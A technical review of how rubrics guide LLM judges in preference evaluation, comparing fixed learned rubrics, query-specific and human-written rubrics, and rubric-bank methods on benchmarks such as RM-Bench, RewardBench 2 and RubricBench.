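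So a written list can largely determine a capable judge's verdicts, even when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. The same experiment would be easy to run on *Auto-Rubric*. If Qwen3-32B still picked the usual winners about as often with a rubric learned from flipped HelpSteer3 labels, the original rubric probably wasn't controlling its verdicts either.

### What the principles revealed about annotators

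To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 preferences from three collections. A principle's accuracy here is how often it agreed with the annotators on the pairs where it applied.

| Principle: prefer the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
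| uses a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| stresses neutrality over information | 50.0% (very few pairs) | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The biases differ between collections. Annotators in PRISM, which covers values and controversial topics, favour neutral answers, while users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, tend to reject them. The method could also separate groups within a collection. For PRISM annotators from one region who preferred the model Mistral-7b unusually often, the principles suggested that they liked concise answers. That analysis used only 30 pairs and held none back for testing, so it doesn't confirm this explanation.

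The length result needs some care because the judge found an "overly long" response in about 97% of the Chatbot Arena and PRISM pairs, so it was probably just labelling whichever response was longer. People may have preferred those responses for their extra content, despite the padding.

A theme's precision doesn't show whether the theme is a legitimate reason or a bias. "Prefer the overly long response" agrees with PRISM annotators 57.7% of the time, and *Auto-Rubric*'s theme of strict adherence agrees with its held-out labels 59.16% of the time. The datasets and judges differ, so the small gap between these figures isn't meaningful. But a legitimate reason and a bias can have nearly the same score, and only a person reading the text can tell them apart.

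Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between their principles and the labels can't show that annotators used those principles. Several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. They also note that a constitution of a few sentences loses much of what went into the choices, and that when a model already agrees with the annotators, it is hard to test whether the principles have any effect. Their software displays a warning about overinterpretation each time it produces a constitution.

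*Democratic ICAI*, by a different team, tries to recover more of the lost detail by having several personas debate each pair and offer competing reasons.

### A list of criteria leaves the trade-offs open

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), who include Findeis, later found a more basic problem. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, they argue that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. They kept the principles fixed and changed only how they combined them. In one condition, a language model read the list and chose a response. In the others, a model voted on each principle separately and a simple program combined the votes. The table gives average accuracy on test pairs over three datasets and six sets of models. ICAI+ is their improved method, which drops poor principles early and rewrites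 doubtful ones using examples of their failures.

| How the principles are combined | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Two methods with those accuracies would agree on about 53% if their errors were unrelated, and on at most 96%. So the principles constrain the verdict, but much still depends on the method that applies them. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own implicit policy.

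The language model probably relied partly on its own sense of quality, not only on the principles. The principles were chosen to maximise the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs, where the vote scored 69.5% and the language model 66.4%. On new pairs, the majority vote fell by 8.8 points and the language model by only 1.9. If the language model had relied entirely on the principles, its accuracy should have fallen more, because they fit the training pairs too closely.

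In the ICAI+ column, where the principles are better, the majority vote does almost as well as the language model, and their agreement rises to 78.4%. Clearer criteria leave less for the judge to interpret. But different models apply the same principle differently. When two models both consider a principle relevant, they favour the same response about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeats the judgement. So even with a perfect rule for combining votes, the result would still depend partly on how the judge interprets the principles.

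The dinner pair has this kind of conflict. The curry keeps to the user's diet, while the risotto has fuller instructions. The HelpSteer3 rubric includes both adherence and detail as criteria but doesn't rank them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for a judge that picks a winner without stating the extra assumption it needed. Under the paper's strict rule, one response wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflict, the judge has to defer. A judge that picks the curry agrees with the annotator but has added its own assumption that a dietary limit outweighs detail.

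The first version of *Auto-Rubric* prompted its judge to select the criteria relevant to the query and then choose the response that met the most of them. Taken literally, that rule could favour the risotto, which might win on both clarity and detail. The later version prompts the judge only for a ranking based on the criteria. Comparing the judge's overall verdict with a majority vote over the five themes would show how often its own weighting decides the result, and would take five extra calls per pair.

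### Editing the rubric

A developer who wants to correct a judge can test the rubric by editing it and checking whether the edit has the intended effect. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the rubric and the judge as one measuring instrument that should be audited again after every edit. Rubrics can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so an edit that fixes one may not help another.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the rubric clauses on which several judges disagreed and, as a control, made the same number of edits to randomly chosen clauses. The targeted edits raised a standard measure of agreement between judges by 0.074 more than the random ones on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, but had no detectable effect on the medical benchmark HealthBench. On SummEval, the judges had therefore responded to the content of the edits and not just to a longer prompt, but they came no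 closer to the human ratings. Their correlation with those ratings was 0.494 with the targeted edits and 0.516 with the random ones.

The edits were made without human labels, so they could get the judges to apply a clause the same way even if that way was wrong. A developer with preference pairs can do better by writing down, before an edit, which verdicts should change. Adding "a dietary limit outweighs any advantage in detail" to the rubric should reverse a wrong verdict on the dinner pair and not affect any pair that doesn't involve a diet. If other verdicts also change, the judge is applying the sentence more broadly than the developer intended.

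## Testing a fixed rubric on new queries

A fixed rubric is worth having only if the criteria behind people's preferences recur from one query to the next. Xie and colleagues assume that they do, and their benchmark scores partly test the assumption. But a new pair can differ from the pairs that produced the rubric in three ways, and papers often treat them as one:

| Test | What is new | Example, for a rubric learned from everyday chat |
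|---|---|---|
| Same-kind | Only the particular queries | A user wants a vegan lunch for six |
| New-domain | The subject or the type of task | A user wants a function that merges two sorted lists |
| Misleading-pair | The selection, which favours pairs where the worse response looks better | The dinner pair, where the rejected recipe is longer and more inviting |

The likely cause of a low score depends on the test. On queries of the same kind, the criteria are probably too narrow or fitted the original pairs by chance. In a new domain, criteria that work for chat may be irrelevant to code. On misleading pairs, the criteria may be right, but the judge may give them too little weight and choose an attractive but worse response.

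The easiest test of a rubric uses new queries of the same kind as those it was learned from, but Xie and colleagues report few such results. They tested each of the five themes alone on held-out pairs, but report the whole rubric's accuracy only on public benchmarks, whose queries come from other sources.

### Rubrics learned from different labels

Rubrics learned from human labels (HelpSteer3) and from GPT-4's labels (UltraFeedback) perform almost equally well, although the two datasets contain different queries. With Qwen3-8B as judge, they average 84.60% and 84.42% over the four benchmarks. Across the seven judges that Xie and colleagues tried, the human-label rubric ranges from 1.4 points ahead with GPT-4o to 1.0 point behind with Qwen3-14B.

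Two unrelated samples of pairs produced equally useful rubrics, which would be unlikely if preferences depended mostly on the details of each query. This supports the assumption only weakly, because both datasets cover broad requests to a chatbot, and Qwen3-32B, which wrote both rubrics, may produce similar rubrics whatever pairs it is given.

HelpSteer3 would allow a better experiment, because it has separate general, code, science and multilingual parts. A developer could learn one rubric from each part and test all four on held-out pairs from every part. The criteria would recur across domains if the general rubric did as well on code pairs as the code rubric, but only within a domain if each rubric did best on its own part. Each rubric's accuracy on its own part would also supply the missing test on new queries of the same kind.

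### Gains by domain

Xie and colleagues learned the HelpSteer3 rubric from general chat and applied it unchanged to mathematics, code and safety. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. The last column, added here, divides the gain by the error rate without the rubric.

| Part of the benchmark | No rubric (%) | Rubric (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 70.37 | 77.00 | 6.63 | 22% |
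| RM-Bench, mathematics | 89.29 | 91.89 | 2.60 | 24% |
| RM-Bench, code | 74.90 | 76.95 | 2.05 | 8% |
| RM-Bench, safety-refuse | 94.68 | 96.64 | 1.96 | 37% |
| RM-Bench, safety-response | 85.42 | 85.35 | −0.07 | None |
| RewardBench 2, ties | 56.86 | 82.35 | 25.49 | 59% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 77.13 | 87.47 | 10.34 | 45% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 65.68 | 74.53 | 8.84 | 26% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 46.88 | 52.50 | 5.62 | 11% |
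| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 85.79 | 86.34 | 0.55 | 4% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 92.93 | 93.13 | 0.20 | 3% |

On RM-Bench, the judge gains the most points in chat, which Xie and colleagues expected because the rubric came from chat. But the judge also had far more room to improve there. The rubric removed a slightly larger share of errors in mathematics than in chat, so by that measure it carried over fully to mathematics.

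On RewardBench 2, by contrast, the rubric corrects only one mathematics query out of 183. The benchmarks' designs may explain the difference. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, the rubric adds 4.54 points in mathematics. Since the hard comparisons are a third of the total, the others must have gained only about 1.6 points on average. The rubric may therefore help in mathematics mainly by making the judge less sensitive to style, and do little to help it find mistakes in the working.

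The focus gain is also only one query out of 495, but the judge already got 93% of that subset right. Factuality and safety account for about 70% of the extra correct answers on RewardBench 2. The factuality gain is notable because a general rubric contains no facts about the query. The most likely explanation is that the rubric led the judge to check claims it would otherwise have accepted.

Among the ordinary domains, the evidence for transfer is weakest for code. RM-Bench has only 228 code queries, so a score near 77% has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, and the 2.05-point gain could be due to chance.

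The rubric has mixed results on safety. The safety-response part of RM-Bench contains requests that sound alarming but are harmless, so the right response answers them. The rubric adds 4.03 points on the hard comparisons in this part, but the overall score for the part falls slightly, so scores on the remaining comparisons must have fallen by about 2 points on average. The HelpSteer3 rubric has no theme on when to refuse, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criteria from general chat may miss the finer points of specialised areas such as adversarial safety. They suggest learning a separate rubric for such areas.

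RM-Bench's hard comparisons also test the fixed rubric on misleading pairs. Across all domains, accuracy on them rises from 77.74% to 82.42%, about twice the gain on the benchmark as a whole. In chat, it rises from 36.95%, well below chance, to 50.90%. The fixed rubric makes the judge less likely to choose a well-formatted wrong answer in chat, but the judge still does so about half the time.

### Comparisons with query-specific rubrics

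All of these gains are measured against a judge with no rubric. In other studies that compare a general rubric with criteria written for each query, the general rubric usually does worse. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, a policy trained with one fixed generic list did worse than policies trained with rubrics written for each prompt. This is indirect evidence about judging, because the experiments measured the policy after training. The generic list was also predefined, so the result doesn't cover lists learned from preferences.

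Research reports provide a more direct comparison. These are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences for more than 5,000 queries in this way:

1. They built a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, from web pages. A language model turned paths through the graph into research questions, and GPT-5 reworded the questions to sound like real users.
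2. Several language models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi-DeepResearch, wrote candidate reports under varied settings.
3. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the best two for each query.
4. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared the reports. At least three judged each pair independently, and the majority decided the label.

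They then trained a rubric generator that gives each criterion a weight. A judge rates a report on each criterion from 1 to 10, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With wₖ as the weight of criterion k and vₖ as its rescaled rating, the report's score is

S(report) = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

The training method has the generator write several rubrics for a query and reinforces those with higher rewards than the others. A rubric gets +1 if the preferred report scores higher under it and −1 otherwise. It also gets a bonus if another language model rates it as coherent, relevant and complete, and loses 1 if a program can't parse it.

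Lv and colleagues split the queries 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, with every topic in all three, so the roughly 500 test queries are new but their topics are not. Human-written general rubrics reportedly stayed near chance at picking the preferred report, while the trained generator's rubrics reached about 65%. With 500 pairs the standard error is about 2 points, so sampling noise would not explain a gap of that size.

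However, the generator's rubrics differ from the general ones in two ways. They are specific to the query, and they reflect about 4,000 expert preferences that were not used to write the general ones. Lv and colleagues found that the trained generator also beat a model they only prompted to write query-specific rubrics. So part of the advantage comes from the preferences, and a general rubric learned from the same 4,000 pairs might also do better than chance.

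The selection of reports matters even more. The reviewers had already removed the reports with obvious errors, poor organisation and weak reasoning, which are the faults that a general rubric describes. The remaining choice was between two good reports, with few such faults left for general criteria to detect.

For the same reason, 65% may be a better result than it looks. Experts who choose between two good reports probably disagree often. If, for illustration, each expert independently has a 70% chance of preferring the more popular of the two, the majority of three will choose that report 78% of the time, so even a perfect rubric would match only 78% of the labels.

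### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs from existing collections, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. People wrote a rubric for each query. The pairs are 36.5% chat, 23.9% coding, 23.8% science and mathematics, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety.

Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

| Condition | What qualifies |
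|---|---|
| Complex instruction | The query makes several demands, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for instance, rules out jargon. |
| Surface bias | The rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident or professional in tone. |
| Process failure | When several judge models wrote out their evaluations, the reasoning contained at least two distinct errors, such as an invented step or a forgotten constraint. |

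The annotators wrote the rubrics from the query alone. For the dinner query, they would have had to foresee, without seeing the risotto recipe, that stock can break a vegetarian diet. Two people drafted criteria independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only what both supported. Each rubric has between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria, and most have 4 to 6. The reviewers tested some of the safety and reasoning rubrics on other model responses to check that the criteria could separate good responses from bad ones.

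Random guessing would score 50%, but many judges score less. The selection causes this. Let f be the share of pairs on which a judge simply follows surface appeal, m the share of pairs where surface appeal points to the wrong response, and q the judge's accuracy when it ignores appearances. Then

accuracy = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)q

If f = 0.5 and q = 0.65, the judge scores 62.5% on a benchmark where appearances mislead in 40% of pairs, and 42.5% on one where they mislead in 80%. (All of these numbers are invented.) The process-failure condition lowers scores further, because it selects pairs on which judge models have already reasoned badly. A RubricBench score therefore doesn't estimate a judge's accuracy on ordinary queries, but it is useful for comparing rubrics under the same judge.

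Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for seven judges, five of which appear below. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran their own comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics*, so the two sets of scores for GPT-OSS-120B differ slightly.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Judge's own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
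| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, run by Sun and colleagues | 55.2 | 59.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4, run by Sun and colleagues | 61.1 | 60.3 | Not reported |

Human-written rubrics outperform those the judges generate themselves by 22 to 28 points. Stronger judges reduce the gap only slightly, and GPT-5.4 does no better with its own rubric than with none. Newer models might narrow the gap.

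Extra computation doesn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sample more rubrics for each query, its accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 samples to 46.8% with 32. Having the right criteria matters much more than the length of the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it generated itself.

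The judges' ability to follow a rubric can't explain much of the gap, because human evaluators show a similar one. On 100 of the pairs, they picked the labelled winner 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini picked it 83% and 54% of the time with the same two sets of rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves with the human ones. Five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh. Their matching rule rejects any criterion noticeably broader than the human one, so "the response covers every part of the request" would count as a hallucination if the human rubric listed the parts. A general rubric would therefore score very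 badly on this measure, even if it led the judge to the right verdicts.

The effect is largest for safety. Under one method, Gemini-3-Flash picked the labelled winner in 25.3% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones. Its rubrics tended to check whether a response did everything the user asked, so they rewarded compliance with requests that should have been refused. A rubric that omits the deciding consideration can be worse than no rubric. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored 60.0% on safety with no rubric and 48.8% with its own.

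### No score for the 70-pair rubric

The RubricBench gap is for rubrics that a model writes from the query without seeing any preferences, so it doesn't directly measure how well a fixed rubric learned from labelled pairs performs. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report a score for such a rubric.

The RubricBench results include an entry called Auto-Rubric, which scores 56.8% with Gemini-3-Flash, but it doesn't seem to use a fixed rubric. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that derive a rubric from each instruction, and give its average length as 13.2 criteria. A fixed rubric has the same number of criteria for every query, so its average would be a whole number. The entry's score is also almost identical to the 56.4% that Gemini-3-Flash gets without a rubric.

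The missing test would need only 1,147 judge calls per condition, with one vote per pair. The natural conditions are no rubric, the HelpSteer3 rubric, the judge's own rubric and the human rubric. Since some of the pairs come from HelpSteer3, a developer should first remove any used to learn the rubric. A score near 58% would mean that the learned rubric works about as well as those models write unaided. A score above 70% would suggest that 70 labels had supplied much of what the models' own rubrics lack.

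The existing evidence is mixed on whether the fixed rubric would help on RubricBench. The rubric raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons by 14 points, which suggests that it would help against surface bias. But even with that gain, the judge's accuracy on those comparisons was only at chance, and RubricBench combines misleading appearances with unstated requirements.

### General criteria and decisive details

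The two sets of evidence are compatible, partly because they come from different comparisons. A fixed rubric can be better than no rubric and worse than a good query-specific one, and nearly all the results above fit that ranking.

The benchmarks also use different pairs. In some pairs, the responses differ in a general quality such as accuracy. In others, both responses are competent and the preference depends on a detail of the request. Suppose a judge with a fixed rubric is right on 90% of pairs of the first type and 55% of the second. If 80% of a benchmark's pairs are of the first type, the judge scores 83%. If only 20% are, the same judge scores 62%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how one rubric could score high on RewardBench 2 and low on RubricBench even if its accuracy on each type of pair stays the same.

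In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. One response asks for the rate, while the other assumes 3% and calculates the savings. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and rules out calculating from guessed figures, so the first response wins.

The HelpSteer3 rubric covers missing information. One of its checks is whether a response states its assumptions, asks for clarification or gives a conditional answer. This check is relevant to the new query, as it surely is to many others. But if the second response says that it assumed 3%, both responses pass the check, so it doesn't decide between them.

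In another example, a user wants Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. One response gives a partial converter but claims it handles them all. The other explains the problem and handles a defined subset, and human annotators prefer it. The fixed rubric's theme of strict adherence favours the response that promises everything the user asked for, but its theme of factual accuracy counts against confident claims without support. The judge's choice would therefore depend on which theme it puts first.

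A fixed rubric assumes that criteria recur across queries, which is easier to defend for the requirements themselves than for their wording. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of staying within a budget, which applies to hotels, restaurants and hired cars although the amounts and extra fees differ. A fixed rubric can state this shared requirement, but the judge has to work out the particulars. Judges do this well when the query makes the particulars clear and badly when it leaves them unstated, as queries in RubricBench often do.

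A developer can find out which situation applies by running the judge with the fixed rubric on a few hundred recent queries with labelled responses and reading the cases where it disagrees with the label. If the judge mostly overlooked things the rubric mentions, clearer wording or a stronger judge may be enough. If most of the errors involve requirements specific to individual queries, no fixed rubric will correct them.

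### People who disagree

Criteria can also fail to recur because people want different things from the same response. If 60% of users prefer the curry recipe and 40% prefer the risotto, a fixed rubric that always picks the curry is wrong for 40% of them, however well written it is. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, therefore learn a separate rubric for each user. A model reads what the user wrote for earlier tasks and proposes criteria. The method then discards any criterion that too few of those texts satisfy, and at the strictest setting a single exception is enough. Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for criteria that score the user's own text above other systems' imitations of it. Qiu and colleagues report that the learned rubrics generalise across users and tasks. This approach narrows the recurrence assumption,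 since only one person's criteria need to stay the same from task to task. But it infers those criteria from how a person writes, which may not match what they prefer to read. Someone who writes terse emails might still want a recipe with every step explained.

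## Fitting the rubric to each new query

A fixed rubric does worst on pairs where the preference depends on a detail of the query. A model that writes a rubric from the query alone can name such details, but without preference data it often names the wrong ones. Several methods try to combine the two approaches by learning from past data which requirements matter and then fitting them to each query. A developer can select a few learned criteria from a rubric bank for each query, rewrite stored criteria to suit the query, or train a rubric generator to write new ones.

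### Selecting criteria from a rubric bank

Sun and colleagues argue that rubrics written by unaided models fail because they describe good responses in general, while a hard pair needs criteria that separate two close responses. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, starts much as *Auto-Rubric* does. A language model sees a pair with its label and writes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better than the rejected one. The method then keeps about 1,000 criteria, rather than merging them into a few themes, and learns from the labels when to use each one and how much weight to give it. It trains on 36,591 pairs from all parts of HelpSteer3, about 520 times as many as *Auto-Rubric* uses.

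For each criterion, the judge gives both responses a pass or a fail and also names the better one. A program turns these verdicts into a number, z. It starts at 1 if only response A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they get the same verdict. The program then adds 0.25 if the judge considers A better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if it considers B better. The margin between the responses to query x is

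F(x, A, B) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where the sum runs over the criteria and A wins if F is positive. The weight wᵢ is the same for every query and can't be negative. The relevance αᵢ(x) depends on the query: a small neural network, the selector, sets it from the words in the query. The relevances add up to 1, and most of them are exactly 0.

Here is the calculation for the dinner pair, with the curry as response A and invented numbers:

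| Criterion | α | w | Judge's verdicts | z | α · w · z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ingredient fits the user's diet | 0.6 | 1.5 | Only the curry passes, and it is better | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Every step is fully explained | 0.3 | 0.8 | Both pass, and the risotto is better | −0.25 | −0.060 |
| The dish fits the time limit | 0.1 | 1.0 | Both pass, and the curry is better | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The curry scores 1.09 higher, so it wins. A judge that reads a list of criteria has to decide whether diet matters more than detail, but here the numbers determine this, and a developer can read them.

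Training adjusts the selector and the weights to minimize log(1 + e^(−F)) over the labelled pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with F in place of the gap between two scores. An extra penalty discourages the selector from choosing near-duplicate criteria together. The method is therefore a small trained reward model, with fewer than 1.5 million parameters, whose inputs are verdicts on written criteria.

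The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less, which the current bank gets wrong or only just gets right. Suppose the judge misses the chicken stock and passes both recipes on diet, though it still slightly favours the curry. The first z falls to 0.25 and the margin to 0.19, so the dinner pair is now among those collected. The language model then writes new criteria for the collected pairs.

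It also writes new responses for them, called hard negatives. Given the query and the preferred response, the model writes an alternative that looks plausible but is worse in some important way, such as a chickpea curry that contains fish sauce. The method then trains on either this alternative or the original rejected response, whichever has the lower margin. This supplies difficult pairs without annotators, but nobody checks their labels. If the model accidentally writes a response as good as the preferred one, its margin will be low, so the method is especially likely to choose that mistake.

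Each round ends with pruning, which keeps a criterion if its weight is high enough, if the selector uses it often enough, or if it helps with the current boundary pairs. The program then removes near-duplicates. Labels therefore influence which criteria survive, whereas *Auto-Rubric*'s coding-rate search does not use them. After three rounds the bank has 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each, but only 86 are active. For a new query, the method takes the six criteria with the highest α · w, and the judge assesses all six in one call.

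### Results of the bank on RubricBench

The table gives accuracy in percent on RubricBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge in every row.

| Rubric | Chat | Instruction following | Science and mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 55.2 |
| Judge's own | 54.7 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
| Selected from the bank | 81.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
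| Human | 80.6 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 83.1 |

The bank comes within three pairs of the human rubrics overall. It falls furthest behind on safety, but only by seven pairs out of 80. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to HelpSteer3 having few pairs about refusing requests. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety.

The judge applied the rubrics in different ways. With both its own rubric and the bank, it compared the two responses on each criterion. For its own rubric, it then chose the overall winner itself, while for the bank, a program added up the weighted verdicts. The published prompts don't include the one for human rubrics. In another baseline, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which scored 57.6%, the judge saw one response at a time and answered yes or no to each criterion, with a direct comparison to break ties.

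Scores can depend heavily on whether the judge compares responses or grades each one alone. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one commercial model wrote rubrics and another applied them. Over ten tests, the pair averaged 71.3% when the judge compared responses and 42.1% when it graded each alone, partly because yes-or-no grades often tie. The bank depends much less on this choice. It still scores 79.7% when the judge grades each response separately, so comparing responses explains little of its lead. But nobody has tested the self-written rubrics with a program adding up the verdicts, which would be the fairest comparison.

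The ablations show which parts of the method matter:

| Version | RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| Without the penalty for near-duplicates | 81.1 |
| Without hard negatives | 79.0 |
| New criteria from all pairs, not just boundary pairs | 77.6 |
| Criteria that describe a good response, not the difference between two | 73.5 |
| The same six criteria with equal weights | 64.3 |

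The bank beats the judge's own rubrics by 23.8 points, but replacing its learned weights with equal weights removes 18.5 of those points. Asking the model for differences between responses also helps, but descriptive criteria with learned weights still score 14.5 points above the self-written rubrics. So the explanation from Sun and colleagues covers only part of why self-written rubrics fail. The labels contribute more by setting the weights than by improving the wording of the criteria.

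Yet the method scores 81.5% with only the top criterion for each query. The size of that criterion's weight doesn't change the sign of F, so the judge's answer to one question decides each pair. Sun and colleagues conclude that one criterion often decides a hard pair, and that the selector finds it.

Their own counts make this doubtful. Of the selector's 45,693 selections on RubricBench, only 2 are science criteria and 32 are code criteria, although nearly half of the queries are about science, mathematics or code. (The total must cover more than the final six criteria for each query, since those would make only 6,882 selections across the 1,147 queries.) Proofs and programs are therefore nearly always judged by general criteria, or by criteria that came from chat, instruction following or safety.

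The role of the weights is also unclear. When fewer than six criteria have a relevance above zero, the method fills the remaining places with other criteria, each with a weight of 1. The learned weights would have to be well above 1 to outweigh several of these added criteria, but the average margin on the training pairs was only 0.43 at the end. Two example pairs in the paper have margins of +6 and −1, which look like sums of equal votes. All this is hard to reconcile with the 18.5-point drop from using equal weights.

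Two simple controls would help. The first applies the bank's most popular general criterion to every query, to test whether selection matters. The second always chooses the shorter response. RubricBench deliberately includes pairs whose rejected response is much longer, so a bank whose learned criteria favour brevity could do well on them. In one published example, the bank's criteria favour a short email reply over one twice its length because the longer one adds things the user didn't ask for.

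The training data may also help on RubricBench, which takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the source of the bank. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared a run of 13 words (or word fragments) with a benchmark. This guards against memorised queries, but the remaining examples still reflect the same annotators' tastes.

On more ordinary pairs, the bank barely changes the average score. Across twelve scores from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averages 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric. The bank raises precise instruction following from 67.5% to 81.9%, but it lowers safety from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2.

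The failures on RubricBench also show the limits of a bank. When one user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the bank's criteria ranked a list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because they rewarded clear structure and none checked whether the response had done the task. For code, 118 of the 159 criteria concern format. In the most heavily weighted tenth of the bank, one criterion requires the formula 6p²(1 − p)², which answers a single question about the chance of hitting exactly two shots. Selection is limited to criteria already in the bank, although a model can reword the chosen ones to suit the query.

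The bank and the human rubrics also make different mistakes, so the bank has matched the human rubrics' accuracy without learning to apply the same standards. Both are right on 798 pairs, only the bank is right on 152, only the human rubrics are right on 155, and both are wrong on 42. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs, so the overlap is surprisingly small for two rubrics with the same judge and the same difficult pairs.

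### Adapting criteria written for other queries

RubricDuo, the method that Deng and colleagues introduced in *From Cases to Criteria*, rewrites stored criteria to fit the new query. It learns from rubrics that people wrote for earlier queries and uses no preference pairs.

Suppose a user wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar stored query is for a family hotel at up to $300 a night, so its rubric checks the nightly rate and ignores fees. Copying that check would allow a bill of $600. The useful checks are in rubrics for other subjects, such as one for restaurant bookings that counts the service charge for large groups as part of the bill, and one for car hire that checks which charges are taxed. All of these rubrics are about staying within a budget, and combining them gives the right criterion: the full price of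 both nights, with every tax and mandatory fee, is at most $300.

RubricDuo finds such criteria in three steps:

1. A language model tags each stored criterion with the requirements it checks, then groups the tags that recur. A limit of $100 for dinner and one of $200 for a trip both go under "budget compliance". Each group keeps links to its original criteria and queries.
2. For a new query, the model picks the relevant groups, looks up similar past queries with their rubrics, and drafts a rubric from both.
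3. For each drafted criterion, the method retrieves stored criteria from the same groups, whatever their subject, and the model uses the details that apply to make the draft more precise.

Deng and colleagues divided RubricBench into 917 queries whose human rubrics fill the store and 230 for testing. Qwen3.7-flash wrote the rubrics and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the judge. The results are averages of three runs:

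| Source of the rubric | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 46.96 |
| Query alone | 47.08 |
| Query and the rubrics of similar queries | 50.65 |
| RubricDuo, first draft | 50.15 |
| RubricDuo with ordinary search instead of groups | 53.00 |
| RubricDuo | 53.34 |
| Human | 75.11 |

RubricDuo gains 6.26 points over rubrics written from the query alone, which closes 22% of the gap to the human rubrics. On 230 queries, this is about 14 more correct verdicts. By the standard-error formula for paired comparisons, a net gain of 14 is at least two standard errors only if at most about 50 verdicts changed between right and wrong. The small variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.09 points) doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of queries, because every run used the same 230.

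The gain seems to come from refining each criterion, since the first draft does no better than showing the model some similar rubrics. The groups add almost nothing measurable, because an ordinary search for similar criteria, by meaning and by keywords, comes within one query of the full method. The hotel example explains well how shared requirements can link different subjects, but these results don't show that such links raise accuracy.

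RubricDuo also helps less when a stronger model writes the rubrics. It raises accuracy from 45.53% to 55.03% with the older Qwen3.5-flash, but only from 54.88% to 55.85% with the newer Qwen3.8-flash, a gain of about two queries. Newer models may already produce most of the requirements that the stored rubrics would supply.

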